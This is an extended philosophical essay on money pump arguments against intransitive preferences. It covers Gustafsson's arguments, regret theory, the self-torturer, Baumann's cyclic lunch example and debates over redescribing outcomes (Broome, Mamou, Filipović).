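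This answer means giving up a sure gain, since the person could have taken one increase and left. So Gustafsson cannot treat giving up a sure gain as a sign of irrationality, because he would then have to condemn an ordinary preference for more money. He can only object to paying for what one could have kept for free. His reply to the infinite case is tentative, but the Upfront Money Pump has only three offers. Someone could therefore reject problems with endless offers and still accept the argument against cyclic preferences.

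### Payments too small to exist

Money pumps also require a fee that the agent is willing to pay. If no fee is small enough, an exploiter can ask for a small chance of a payment instead. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a forum post, questions whether a small enough chance always exists. An exploiter needs a physical way to generate a lottery's odds, and nobody could flip enough coins to produce arbitrarily small probabilities. An agent could therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A so weakly that it wouldn't pay any possible price or take any possible risk to trade one for another.

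Gustafsson assumes that a real preference always has some margin, so he would deny that this agent is rational. The post's own description of the agent supports most of his case, because in practice the agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between A, B and C. If choosing and trading took no money, time or effort, it would always pick A over B and would go around the circle as often as anyone liked. But real trades take time and effort. If the agent minds these at all, they may outweigh its preferences, in which case it will stay where it is. This way of avoiding the loss therefore works only for preferences too weak to affect any choice that takes money, time or effort, so it doesn't help a coffee drinker who would pay a penny for a sweeter cup.

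### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists his assumptions, which for the argument against cycles include decision-tree separability, a margin behind every preference, and backward induction at points that the agent can reach without choosing irrationally. The main one is the principle of unexploitability. Under this principle, an agent acts irrationally if it knows the whole problem and could keep something by refusing every offer, but follows a plan that leaves it with a worse version of the same thing.

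Without such assumptions, avoiding money pumps requires little consistency. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) define invulnerability formally and add a requirement of "maximal opportunism", which, as the name suggests, concerns taking gains as well as avoiding losses. They show that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They also give two further conditions that, combined with maximal opportunism, imply that choices fit a consistent ordering.

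Online discussions often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk following a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The theorems usually cited do not show this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms to a utility function and does not concern losses. The Dutch book theorem concerns losses, but it constrains beliefs, not preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Deriving the axioms from losses requires money pump arguments, which have premises that a person can reasonably deny.

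Critics of this complaint answer that every theorem has premises and that a summary in plain English rarely lists them all. One can also prove a small theorem about money pumps. Let m(x, y) be the most an agent would pay to move from x to y, or a negative number if it would need compensation. Suppose that these amounts never add up to more than zero over a series of moves that ends where it began. Then:

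If m(A, B) > 0 and m(B, C) > 0, then m(C, A) < 0.

Otherwise, the round trip from A to B to C and back to A would have a positive total. The proof is correct, but it depends heavily on the definition of m. Giving every pair a fixed number assumes that the agent can compare all options and that its earlier trades and plans don't affect what it will pay. A resolute professor does not fit this definition. The result also rules out only cycles, and expected utility theory requires much more.

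The largest gap between the two is completeness. Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, continuity and the standard version of independence depend on it, but his argument against cycles doesn't. Suppose someone cannot compare an apple with an orange, and adding a penny to the apple doesn't make them comparable. Starting with an apple and a penny, this person might swap them for an orange, and then swap the orange for an apple without the penny. They would have lost a penny through swaps that their preferences allowed but didn't require.

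The person can avoid the loss by never taking something they like less than an option they have already turned down. They gave up an apple and a penny, so they now refuse the plain apple and keep the orange. This doesn't go against any preference, because they have no preference between the orange and the apple.

More generally, the rule works for anyone who plans ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose such a person turns down X and later has to choose between Y and Z. Because they planned ahead, they would have turned down X only if at least one of Y and Z was no worse than X. The rule could force them to act against a preference only if it excluded Y, because they prefer X to Y, and left them with Z, although they prefer Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, they would also prefer X to Z. Both options would be worse than X, so they would not have turned X down.

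With cyclic preferences, the rule does conflict with the agent's preferences. Once the professor has turned down B, the rule requires her to refuse C, which she likes less than B. She then keeps A for free, but only by acting against her preference for C over A.

Gustafsson would regard this rule as a form of the mild resolute choice that he rejects. By the time the person chooses between the orange and the plain apple, the apple with the penny is gone, and he sees nothing irrational in taking either fruit. His opponents can agree with that and still say that a person with gaps can avoid any loss by following the rule. He can say that rationality does not require the rule, so the person remains free to make the choices that lead to the loss. That freedom matters because his money pump for gaps relies on the person guarding against choices that they might later make.

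The same disagreement appears in *Why not subagents*, a discussion on LessWrong. One side holds that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising utility. The other replies that this argument considers only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, where an agent with several utility functions turns down a trade if any of them ranks the offer below what it already has. This short-sighted rule can lead to dominated strategies, but that doesn't show that every rule does.

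Another answer is that gaps reflect a lack of precision. A person who could compare apples and oranges more precisely would do slightly better by their own standards, even if the improvement isn't worth the effort. This may be true of some gaps, but it assumes there is a more exact comparison to discover.

### Whether the loss is the fault or a symptom of it

Even if the professor does have to pay, we still need to explain why this counts against her preferences. On the pragmatic reading, cyclic preferences are irrational because they lead to choices with a bad result, namely the loss itself. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes both Dutch books and money pumps in this way, as ways of judging attitudes by their consequences.

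If consequences matter, so does their likelihood. MacIver argues that the mere possibility of a money pump is no more reason to give up intransitive preferences than the possibility of an assault is to stay at home. Few people set out to exploit others this way, and most who ask about someone's preferences are neutral or want to help. Making preferences transitive also takes effort, because it can require knowing about all the options at once and doing a lot of computation. MacIver makes an exception for investment markets, where removing intransitive preferences as one notices them is probably worthwhile.

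Gustafsson can set this comparison aside because he doesn't claim that acyclic preferences are useful. But his judgment that the payment is irrational requires an explanation of why one of the professor's preferences should outweigh three others. She prefers A to A−, so by that comparison she has lost. She also prefers C to A, B to C and A− to B, so she could swap her way from A to A− and prefer the result of every swap to what she gave up. The best explanation is that A− is the same contract as A with less money, so nothing she cares about makes up for the difference, while each of the other comparisons trades rank against salary. That is a good reason to call the payment a loss, but it doesn't show that any of the three trade-offs is mistaken.

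On the diagnostic reading, the loss only reveals a fault that was already there. Ramsey complained that the choices of a person with incoherent beliefs would depend on how the options were presented. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt later developed this into the view that such a person values the same thing in two different ways. David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, similarly held that anyone a bookmaker could exploit has contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

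Christensen's *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001) shows how this can work for beliefs. He imagines a "simple agent" who cares only about money and values every dollar equally, so its degrees of belief justify treating bets at matching odds as fair. If the agent is only one-third sure that a claim is true and only one-third sure that it is false, bets that its beliefs justify as fair can add up to a certain loss, as they did for the rain bettor. Christensen concludes that the beliefs behind the bets do not fit together.

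The agent has to be simple because goods can affect each other's value. A roast duck is worth less to someone who already has one, so a person could reasonably accept either of two bets on ducks but not both together. An agent who values every dollar equally has no such reason to refuse the pair. No real person is so simple, but Christensen argues that the bets only reveal a fault in the agent's beliefs, and that the fault would remain if the agent had more complicated values or no preferences at all.

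Levy discusses Gustafsson's 2013 attempt to diagnose cyclic preferences in a similar way. Much as in the original argument about Mr. S., the professor chooses once from all three contracts, and whichever she takes, she will prefer another. On this view, her preferences are faulty because they cannot lead to a stable choice, and the money pump merely exposes the fault.

Levy objects that her preferences between pairs need not determine what she prefers when all three contracts are available. She might prefer C to A when those are the only options, but not when B is also available. She could then take A and be satisfied with it, or choose at random. Gustafsson had answered that she must choose something, and that whatever she chooses will be worse than some other contract. But Levy thinks this assumes that her pairwise preferences still hold when she chooses among all three, which he disputes.

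The idea of valuing one thing in two ways is also harder to apply to preferences. Arithmetic shows that the rain bettor's two prices conflict. The professor dislikes exchanging A for A− directly, but welcomes each step of the same exchange through C and B. This is a contradiction only if a chain of improvements must itself be an improvement, and people who defend cyclic preferences deny that it must.

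The philosopher Patrick Maher raised a similar objection to Christensen, arguing that the Dutch book needs a principle for combining bets that might already assume the laws of probability. Christensen answers that the argument needs only a general sense that beliefs should fit together, which people can have without knowing those laws. A defender of transitivity could likewise appeal to a sense that comparisons should fit together. But Christensen could blame the agent's beliefs because he had made the agent's values as simple as possible, which can't be done when the values themselves are in question. The claim that C may be worth more next to A than next to B resembles his duck example, in which it is not a fault for value to depend on context.

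So the diagnostic reading avoids the objection that exploiters are rare, but it shows that the professor has contradicted herself only if there is independent support for transitivity. Without that support, it shows only that her verdict on an exchange depends on the route.

Neither reading can identify which preference is wrong. The coffee drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Reversing any one of these preferences produces a consistent order and ends the pump:

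| Preference reversed | New order, best first |
|---|---|
| One lump over two | Two, three, one |
| Two lumps over three | Three, one, two |
| Three lumps over one | One, two, three |

All three orders protect the drinker's money equally well, so the pragmatic reading gives no reason to favour any of them. On the diagnostic reading, the preferences conflict as a set, but the conflict doesn't show which to change, just as the 60/60 beliefs about rain conflict without showing whether rain or dry weather deserves less confidence. A weather forecast could settle the question about rain, but for the coffee, one would have to ask the drinker how much health and taste matter. Always putting health first would reverse only the preference for three lumps over one, while always putting sweetness first would rank three lumps above two and two above one, reversing two of the original preferences. The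 first change is smaller, but that gives a drinker who cares more about sweetness no reason to prefer it.

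## Reasons someone might have for intransitive preferences

The coffee drinker might refuse to reverse any of the three preferences because they think each rests on a good reason. Philosophers and economists have proposed several kinds of reason that could lead a thoughtful person into a cycle. In judging these reasons, it helps to ask whether the person would keep the preferences after seeing the whole cycle, and whether a transitive ranking of more fully described outcomes would lead to the same choices. If such a ranking exists, the cycle appears only because the labels A, B and C leave out something the person cares about.

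### Majority rule over several attributes

In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May showed how a cycle can arise from comparing options on several attributes. Suppose someone is choosing between three possible spouses and prefers whoever is better in most respects:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Middle | Best |

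Someone might compare people on intelligence, looks and wealth, and prefer whoever is better on at least two of the three. If A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth, they will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each attribute by itself gives a transitive ranking, so the cycle comes only from combining the rankings. The same kind of cycle can occur when three voters decide between each pair of three candidates by majority.

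A group has good reasons to vote, since its members may have an equal right to a say and nobody may be able to measure how much each of them cares. But a single person usually has some idea whether a large advantage in looks makes up for a small disadvantage in wealth, and majority rule ignores this. Someone who weighed the sizes of these differences could give each candidate a total score, which would produce a transitive ranking. Even someone who knew only the rankings in the table could see that each candidate comes first once, second once and last once. This is a reason to treat the three alike rather than prefer each to the next, so it is hard to see why anyone would endorse the cycle after looking at the whole table. A fuller description of the outcomes would not help either, because the table already includes all three attributes.

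Defenders of such cycles can reply that this is too much to expect of preferences. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit 2024) recounts an exchange on this point. Donald Davidson, a co-author of the 1955 paper on Mr. S., later compared "preferred to" with "longer than". He argued that a numerical measure of length would have no clear meaning if "longer than" were not transitive, and that we should try just as hard to interpret preferences as transitive. Paul Anand replied with a comparison to sport, where a lower-ranked team may have just the right players to beat the top team. His comparison fits May's example well, since how a candidate fares depends on the opponent. But a fan who sees three teams beat each other in a circle can take the results as evidence that the teams are about equally good, rather than that each is better than the next.

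People may also compare attributes one at a time to save effort. *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) describes a procedure that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied. When options have two attributes, the chooser first checks whether one option is better on both. If not, they ignore any attribute on which the options are similar and decide by the other. If that doesn't settle the choice, they use some further rule, such as going by the more important attribute.

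Suppose an employer rates three job applicants on intelligence and experience. X scores 2 and 6, Y scores 3 and 4, and Z scores 4 and 2, and the employer counts a difference of one point as similar. X and Y are similar in intelligence, so the employer prefers X, who has more experience, and prefers Y to Z for the same reason. But X and Z differ noticeably on both attributes. If the employer decides between them by intelligence, the employer prefers Z to X, which completes the cycle.

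Voorhoeve and Binmore think this procedure is often sensible, because it is easier to compare experience with experience than to weigh experience against intelligence. But they argue that the resulting preferences are not fully considered, and that a rational person would revise them on seeing the cycle. An employer who cares about intelligence has no reason to ignore a one-point difference twice and then treat a two-point difference as decisive. The coffee drinker has a better excuse for ignoring a small difference in sweetness, because the drinker can't taste it.

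### Regret about the other gamble

In regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, a person choosing between two gambles cares about more than the prizes. The person also anticipates the regret of finding out that the other gamble would have paid more. Consider three gambles whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely states occurs:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
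|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Someone who picks A over B will regret it by 2 in state 3. Someone who picks B over A will regret it by 1 in state 1 and by 1 in state 2. If a regret of 2 weighs more than two regrets of 1, the person prefers B to A. By the same reasoning, the person prefers C to B and A to C, which is a cycle.

All three gambles offer an equal chance of winning 1, 2 or 3. In Gustafsson's terms, they are the same prospect if only the prizes matter, so an expected utility maximiser with no other concerns would be indifferent between them. The cycle also depends on a regret of 2 being worse than two regrets of 1. If it were exactly as bad, the person would be indifferent too, and if it were less bad, the cycle would run in the opposite direction.

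The opposite cycle also arises without regret if someone picks whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. A pays more than B in two states out of three, as does B compared with C, and C compared with A. This is the same pattern as in May's table, with states in place of attributes. A similar cycle can occur when a separate draw decides each gamble. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) calls this the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes that average 5. The prizes are 2, 4 and 9 in the first lottery, 1, 6 and 8 in the second, and 3, 5 and 7 in the third. The first pays more than the second with a probability of 5/9, and the same probability applies to the second paying more than the third, and the third more than the first.

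The regret cycle is easier to defend than the majority one, because regret is a real cost to anyone who feels it. It can also be restated as a transitive ranking of richer outcomes. Let each outcome include both the prize and the regret, and let its utility be the prize minus the square of the regret. When the alternative is B, gamble A has an expected utility of

(3 + 2 + (1 − 4)) / 3 = 2/3,

while B, when the alternative is A, has an expected utility of

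((2 − 1) + (1 − 1) + 3) / 3 = 4/3.

The person therefore picks B. But when the alternative is C, A has an expected utility of 4/3, because the regrets are smaller. So the person has ordinary preferences over combinations of money and regret, and A is a different gamble when the alternative is B than when it is C.

This person could also consider the whole cycle and still see nothing wrong with their preferences. Suppose all three gambles are available, and the person measures regret against the best prize passed up. Each gamble then brings a regret of 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, so all three have an expected utility of 1/3, and the person can take any of them. Loomes and Sugden's *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* extends their theory to choices between more than two options, and shows that someone with intransitive preferences between pairs will not cycle forever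 and that a money pump cannot bankrupt them.

That leaves open whether the person would pay a single fee in the Upfront Money Pump, where the last offer would now be to swap A for B. Someone who at that point would regret passing up only A or B would take B, and the pump would work as before. But someone who would also regret having turned down C still sees all three gambles as equally good, so they have no reason to pay.

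The defence works only if the person would actually feel the regret. If someone would never learn what the other gamble paid and still had the same preferences, anticipated regret could not explain those preferences. The person would then need some other reason to care which of two gambles with identical chances they hold.

### The self-torturer

In 1990, the philosopher Warren Quinn described a cycle that arises from changes too small to feel. In Voorhoeve and Binmore's account, Alice wears a portable machine that gives her a constant electric current, controlled by a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. She first tries out the dial and finds that neighbouring settings feel equally comfortable, though she can tell distant settings apart. Once a week, she may then turn the dial up by one in exchange for $10,000, but she can never turn it back down. Each step seems to leave her no less comfortable,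 so she always has a reason to take it. At 1,000 she has $10 million and is in such pain that she would give back all the money to return to 0.

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, gives a gentler example. A coffee drinker earns one cent for every grain of sugar in the cup and can't taste a single extra grain. The drinker would always accept one more, but would rather have one cent and a cup with one grain than $100 and a disgusting cup with 10,000 grains.

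Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that Quinn's description of Alice contradicts itself. Suppose she writes down how she feels at every setting on the way up. If no step changed what she wrote, she would still be writing "no discomfort" at 1,000. So at least one step must make a difference, however small the steps are. Alice need not be able to detect every change in current for this to be true. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts doesn't register most small increases in voltage, but if the voltage rises in tiny steps, one of them will still change the reading from 0 to 1.

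A person may feel differently at the same setting on different occasions, so Voorhoeve and Binmore describe each setting by the chances of various levels of pain. At setting 10, Alice might have $100,000 and an 18% chance of slight discomfort at any moment, and at setting 11, $110,000 and a 19% chance. She might not notice the higher chance if she only switched back and forth between the two, because how a current feels can depend on the one before it. But she can't learn from that comparison what happens as she climbs from 0 to 1,000.

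The philosopher Erik Carlson revised the puzzle to avoid the contradiction. In his version, Alice accepts that a step may slightly increase her pain, but thinks $10,000 is always worth the extra pain. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that she is using the same shortcut as the employer. Because the pain at neighbouring settings is similar, she ignores the difference and looks only at the money, so she never asks whether the extra pain is worth $10,000.

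They suggest that Alice compare each setting with 0 instead. Suppose she finds setting 11 as good as staying at 0 and receiving $60,000, and setting 749 as good as staying at 0 and paying $50,000. Then setting 11 is better than setting 749. This method gives each setting a number, so the ranking must be transitive. Alice can check it by comparing each setting with 1,000, or by comparing distant settings directly, and can reconsider any judgments that conflict.

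The method would produce a transitive ranking whatever Alice's values were, so the ranking alone doesn't show that her earlier preferences were mistaken. Her willingness to pay to undo the result is stronger evidence. She already knew from her experiments how setting 1,000 feels, so she can't blame the outcome on missing information. She would probably not endorse the cycle if she saw all of it, even if she couldn't say at which setting she should have stopped. She also doesn't need richer outcomes to express a considered view, because an ordinary ranking of combinations of money and pain can put a moderate setting first. But to adopt such a ranking, she has to reject at least one step that looked worth taking.

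### Whether "better than" is transitive

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that "better than" is itself not transitive. If they are right, someone who always prefers the better of two options may have cyclic preferences without making a mistake.

Their argument also uses a long series of small steps. Baumann's version begins with three days of severe torture. In the next state, the pain is slightly less intense but lasts much longer, which seems worse overall. Each further state also seems worse than the one before, until the series reaches a hangnail that lasts for a very long time. If "worse than" were transitive, the hangnail would be worse than the torture, but it seems clearly better. Temkin explains this by suggesting that the factors that matter, or how much they matter, can differ from one comparison to another. Duration could then decide between two pains of nearly equal intensity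 but matter little when comparing a hangnail with torture.

John Broome holds that to be better is to have more goodness, and that any relation of having more of something is transitive. On this view, at least one of the comparisons in the series must be wrong. Baumann suggests that one could instead treat "better than" as depending on context, so that one option being better than another implies little about other pairs. Anyone who does this can no longer explain "better" as "having more goodness" and must explain it some other way.

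Critics can also deny that every step makes things worse. Suppose a pain's badness is its intensity multiplied by d/(d + 1), where d is its length in days. At a given intensity, a longer pain is always worse, but each extra day adds less than the last. Three days of torture at intensity 10 would then have a badness of 7.5, and no pain of intensity 7.5 or below can be as bad, however long it lasts. So at some point in the series, making the pain slightly milder but longer can no longer make it worse.

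The same formula implies, uncomfortably, that 79 days at intensity 8, with a badness of 7.9, are worse than a million years at intensity 7.9. Another formula might put the break somewhere less jarring, but any transitive ranking that places the hangnail above the torture must have a break at some step. Temkin and Rachels would rather give up transitivity than accept one. Baumann doubts that the series settles the matter, because it relies on precise exchange rates between the intensity and the length of a pain, and these may not exist.

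Unlike Alice, Temkin and Rachels have considered the whole cycle and still accept it, so they are the clearest case of people who endorse intransitive preferences on reflection. Describing the states in more detail would not capture their view. The descriptions already include how intense the pain is and how long it lasts, so the only thing left to add to each state is what it is being compared with. Adding that would produce a transitive ranking of states-in-a-comparison, but their claim is about the states themselves.

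### Value that depends on the comparison

Baumann defends cyclic preferences without claiming that goodness is cyclic, using only three options. Fred can have a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He likes each dish much more than the one before, and an extra $2 hardly matters to him, so he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti. But $4 does matter to him, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca. Baumann illustrates these preferences with numbers for the gain or loss from each switch:

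| Switch | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

The differences in taste add up across steps, unlike the differences in price. Fred loses 0.002 by going from $2 to $6 in two steps, but gains 0.799 by going back in one. The regret example works the same way, because a difference of 2 counts for more than two differences of 1. Baumann claims more generally that cyclic preferences can be rational if a person cares about at least two things and at least one of them is non-linear in this way. But he thinks someone who compares a banana, an apple and a peach by taste alone, and still prefers them in a circle, is being irrational.

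Baumann denies that each lunch has a total worth to Fred, price included, that he could compare with the others. He thinks a desire has a strength only in relation to alternatives, so preferring one thing to another is more basic than wanting something to a certain degree. He also denies that Fred could decide by considering all three lunches at once, because a preference among three options must be built from preferences between pairs. Whichever lunch Fred picks, he therefore prefers another. This makes him worse off than the person in the regret example, who is happy with any gamble when all three are available. Baumann concludes that Fred is rationally required to pick a lunch, but not any particular one.

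Baumann thinks Fred is not at fault, because Fred can't do better given what he cares about, and that the money pump could therefore reveal at most a blameless kind of irrationality. But Fred may be able to do better by reconsidering the prices. With Baumann's numbers, Fred treats a difference of $4 as about 800 times as important as a difference of $2. Baumann specifies that Fred notices the $2, so Fred can't say he missed it, as the coffee drinker can with a lump of sugar. Once Fred sees that two increases he considered negligible add up to the difference he minds so much, he might well decide that he had given each too little weight.

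Baumann accepts that no rational cycle can include both good and bad options, because a good option must be better than a neutral one, and a neutral option better than a bad one. Now suppose all three restaurants add the same service charge. The price differences between the lunches stay the same, so on Baumann's model Fred's cycle remains. But if the charge is high enough, a lunch becomes worse than going without, which we can treat as neutral. Unless all three lunches reach that point at exactly the same charge, some charge will make one lunch bad while another is still good, and the cycle will break Baumann's rule. Fred can therefore keep his cycle only if the highest charge he would accept is exactly the same for each lunch, and nothing in the example suggests that it is.

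The view also requires changes to other parts of decision theory. Baumann finds it implausible that one gamble should dominate another that offers the same chances of the same prizes, as happens with Gustafsson's three die tickets. He concludes that the dominance principle needs some modification, which would also block the argument from the tickets.

Fred's preferences would no longer form a cycle if each option included what he compares it with, so that "pizza, compared with saltimbocca" was a different option from "pizza, compared with spaghetti". Baumann rejects this because it makes transitivity empty. Preferring spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti would imply nothing about saltimbocca and pizza, so Fred could neither satisfy transitivity nor violate it. In the regret example, the added detail was a feeling, and a single formula gave a value to every combination of prize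 and regret. Nothing in the story suggests that Fred enjoys his pizza any more or less for having turned down the saltimbocca, so he has no such feeling to add.

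## Redescribing outcomes until the loss disappears

Adding detail to outcomes can turn a cycle like Fred's into a ranking. It can also make the money an agent loses to a pump count as the price of something the agent wanted.

### Paying for the thrill

A gambler bets $10 at a time on red at a European roulette table. Of the wheel's 37 pockets, 18 are red, so the gambler loses an average of 27 cents per spin, or about $27 over a hundred spins. The gambler knows the odds and prefers more money to less, so each bet looks like a choice against the gambler's preferences. The obvious reply is that the gambler is paying to gamble, just as many people spend $27 on an evening out without anyone calling it a money pump.

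On this description, an outcome includes the excitement of the spin as well as the money, and betting makes sense if the excitement is worth more than 27 cents. This is probably true of many gamblers, but it may not be true of all of them. Suppose the casino installs a machine that takes the stakes for a hundred spins and instantly pays out the total, at the same odds but with no wheel to watch. Someone who plays for the excitement of the wheel should find this a poor substitute. If a gambler likes the machine just as much, that excitement can't explain their bets.

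A defender could then suggest that the gambler values the moment of hope before the total appears or, if that fails too, simply values losing money this way. The formal theory of utility sets no limit on such redescriptions.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose the dean offers the professor contract C, then B, then A, at $20 a swap, and repeats the three offers for ever. She always accepts, and her money never runs out. As with the coffee drinker, no utility function over the three options fits her preferences. But we can attach the numbers to something else. Call a complete record of the dean's offers and her responses a history, and let h* be the history she actually produces. Then define

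u(h) = 1 if h = h*, and u(h) = 0 for every other history.

This is a choice-fitted utility function, because we built it from her choices. It ranks some of her possible histories as follows:

| History | Contract at the end | Fees | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every offer | A | None | 0 |
| Swaps once, then stops | C | $20 | 0 |
| Goes round twice, then stops | A | $120 | 0 |
| Accepts every offer | The swaps never end | $60 a round, for ever | 1 |

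Accepting each offer from the dean keeps h* possible, while a single refusal rules it out for good. So she maximises this utility function by accepting every offer, even though after a hundred rounds she has paid $6,000 and holds the contract she started with.

Her preferences between contracts are still cyclic, but the utility function doesn't represent them. Contract A no longer has a utility of its own, since it appears in histories worth 0 and in the one worth 1.

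The method works for any other behaviour too, even if the agent doesn't know which offers will come. Suppose a rule determines what the agent does after every possible series of events. Assign a utility of 1 to every history in which all the agent's actions agree with the rule, and 0 to the rest. (If the rule sometimes tells the agent to choose by tossing a coin, either choice agrees with the rule.) Following the rule then guarantees a utility of 1, the maximum. This covers someone who refuses every trade and someone who trades only on Tuesdays. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts) gives the example of a creature that just twitches.

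The result is the same if the professor plans ahead. In the Upfront Money Pump, she pays the fee at once, so we assign utility 1 to the history in which she does that. Gustafsson's argument counts against her paying only if she prefers keeping A for free to keeping it for a fee, but according to the fitted function, she prefers to pay.

### The case for letting people describe their own outcomes

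Real people care about how they got what they have. AI Impacts gives the example of a traveller whose airline boasts of having money-pumped them by selling them a series of flights. The traveller isn't worried, presumably because they wanted the trip. Someone who looked only at where the traveller started and finished would count the fares as a pure loss.

Descriptions of outcomes that leave out things people care about can make sensible people look confused. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend offers you a choice of two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one you leave. You would take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples, you politely take the small one. These choices form a cycle only if "the big apple" is the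 same outcome whether it leaves your friend with the orange or the small apple.

John Broome's example of Maurice has become the standard one. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. If we divide staying at home into two outcomes, his ranking is transitive:

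1. Home, without being a coward
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, as a coward

Decision theory already allows outcomes to be redescribed in this way. Leonard Savage, who wrote one of its founding texts in 1954, wanted the description of each consequence to include everything that matters to the person choosing.

There is also a principled reason not to interfere. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes the Humean view that no single preference can be irrational. David Hume's own example was preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean adds that some sets of preferences are irrational in combination, such as those that violate transitivity, while an extreme Humean does not. On either version, an observer has no grounds for telling the professor that a lifetime of swapping contracts isn't worth having.

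### What unlimited redescription costs

If this freedom has no limits, transitivity rules out no preferences, as Baumann objected in Fred's case. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows this with an investor called Herb, who wants only a high return on his shares. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he likes or hates the idea of buying a share depending on the alternative, for reasons unrelated to returns. Few people would call these preferences rational. But Herb can remove the cycle by dividing Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault", at the top of his ranking, and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", at the bottom. Anyone with a cycle can do the same. A moderate Humean who accepts this can no longer criticise anyone's choices, since they recognised only faults of consistency.

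Unlimited redescription also makes a utility function useless for prediction. Suppose the professor has gone round the circle twice, and we want to predict whether she will go round again. One function assigns 1 to the history in which she continues, and another assigns 1 to the history in which she now walks away. Both fit everything she has done so far, so we can't pick the right one without already knowing what she will do.

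We can use Maurice's ranking to predict his choice among all three options if we assume that staying at home would still be cowardly, because he would be turning down the mountains. Home is then at the bottom of his ranking, so he should go to Rome. If he stays at home anyway, the story about cowardice was wrong or incomplete. We can't predict Herb's choice among all three shares from his ranking, because "Fiat when the alternatives are Renault and Volkswagen" is a new outcome that he can put wherever he likes.

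The agent may also deny caring about the added detail. The philosopher James Dreier, whom Mamou quotes, proposed asking Maurice whether he cares what the alternative to mountaineering is. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences formed a circle, or had noticed but didn't care about the alternative, Dreier would call him irrational. We could likewise ask the professor whether she prefers contract A plus a hundred rounds of swapping to contract A plus $6,000. If she says no, the function that perfectly fits her choices misrepresents her preferences. This conclusion doesn't overrule her tastes, because it relies on her own account of them.

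Dreier turned this idea into a test. Maurice's ranking implies that he would rather stay at home without being a coward than go mountaineering. He can't face that choice, because staying at home is cowardly once mountaineering is an option. But he can imagine it, and if he would still go mountaineering, his preferences really are intransitive.

Mamou objects that someone could have Maurice's cycle of preferences for other reasons. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because she loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She would prefer mountaineering to home in any case, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her preferences seem just as reasonable. In her case, the option that needs dividing is Rome, into Rome with and without homesickness. Dreier could ask about every possible division, but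 Mamou thinks that requiring people to check so many imaginary choices to count as rational is too demanding.

Filipović objects that the test is too easy to pass. Herb can sincerely report every imaginary preference that his ranking requires, so he passes, yet his preferences look as circular as before. Anyone who cares about the added detail can pass, however strange their reasons, so the test can expose only people who don't care about it.

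### Limits on which differences count

Broome concludes that rationality itself must limit redescription. Mamou reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems rational, although his preferences between home, Rome and mountaineering form a cycle.
3. Dividing "home" into two outcomes makes his preferences transitive.
4. If people may divide outcomes however they like, transitivity rules out nothing.
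5. So rationality must either forbid some divisions or require people to be indifferent between some of the divided outcomes.
6. A moderate Humean can't accept either of these limits.
7. So a moderate Humean must become an extreme one or give up the view.

Broome offers a version of each limit in step 5. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His requirement of indifference lets people describe outcomes as finely as they like, but they must be indifferent between any two that lack such a difference. Herb's cycle comes back under both principles, because he has either one Fiat outcome or two that he must value equally. Maurice can keep his two ways of staying at home as long as one of them really is cowardly and therefore worse.

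Broome says step 6 holds because both limits condemn a single preference whatever else the person prefers, and Humeans say rationality cannot do that. Mamou rejects this step. He argues that decision theory assumes a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent, so there is nothing left to divide. He leaves the question of whether the description is good to a separate theory. Filipović replies that the alternative to Fiat is highly relevant to Herb, so Mamou's assumption does not stop him. A separate theory could stop Herb only by overruling his view of what is relevant.

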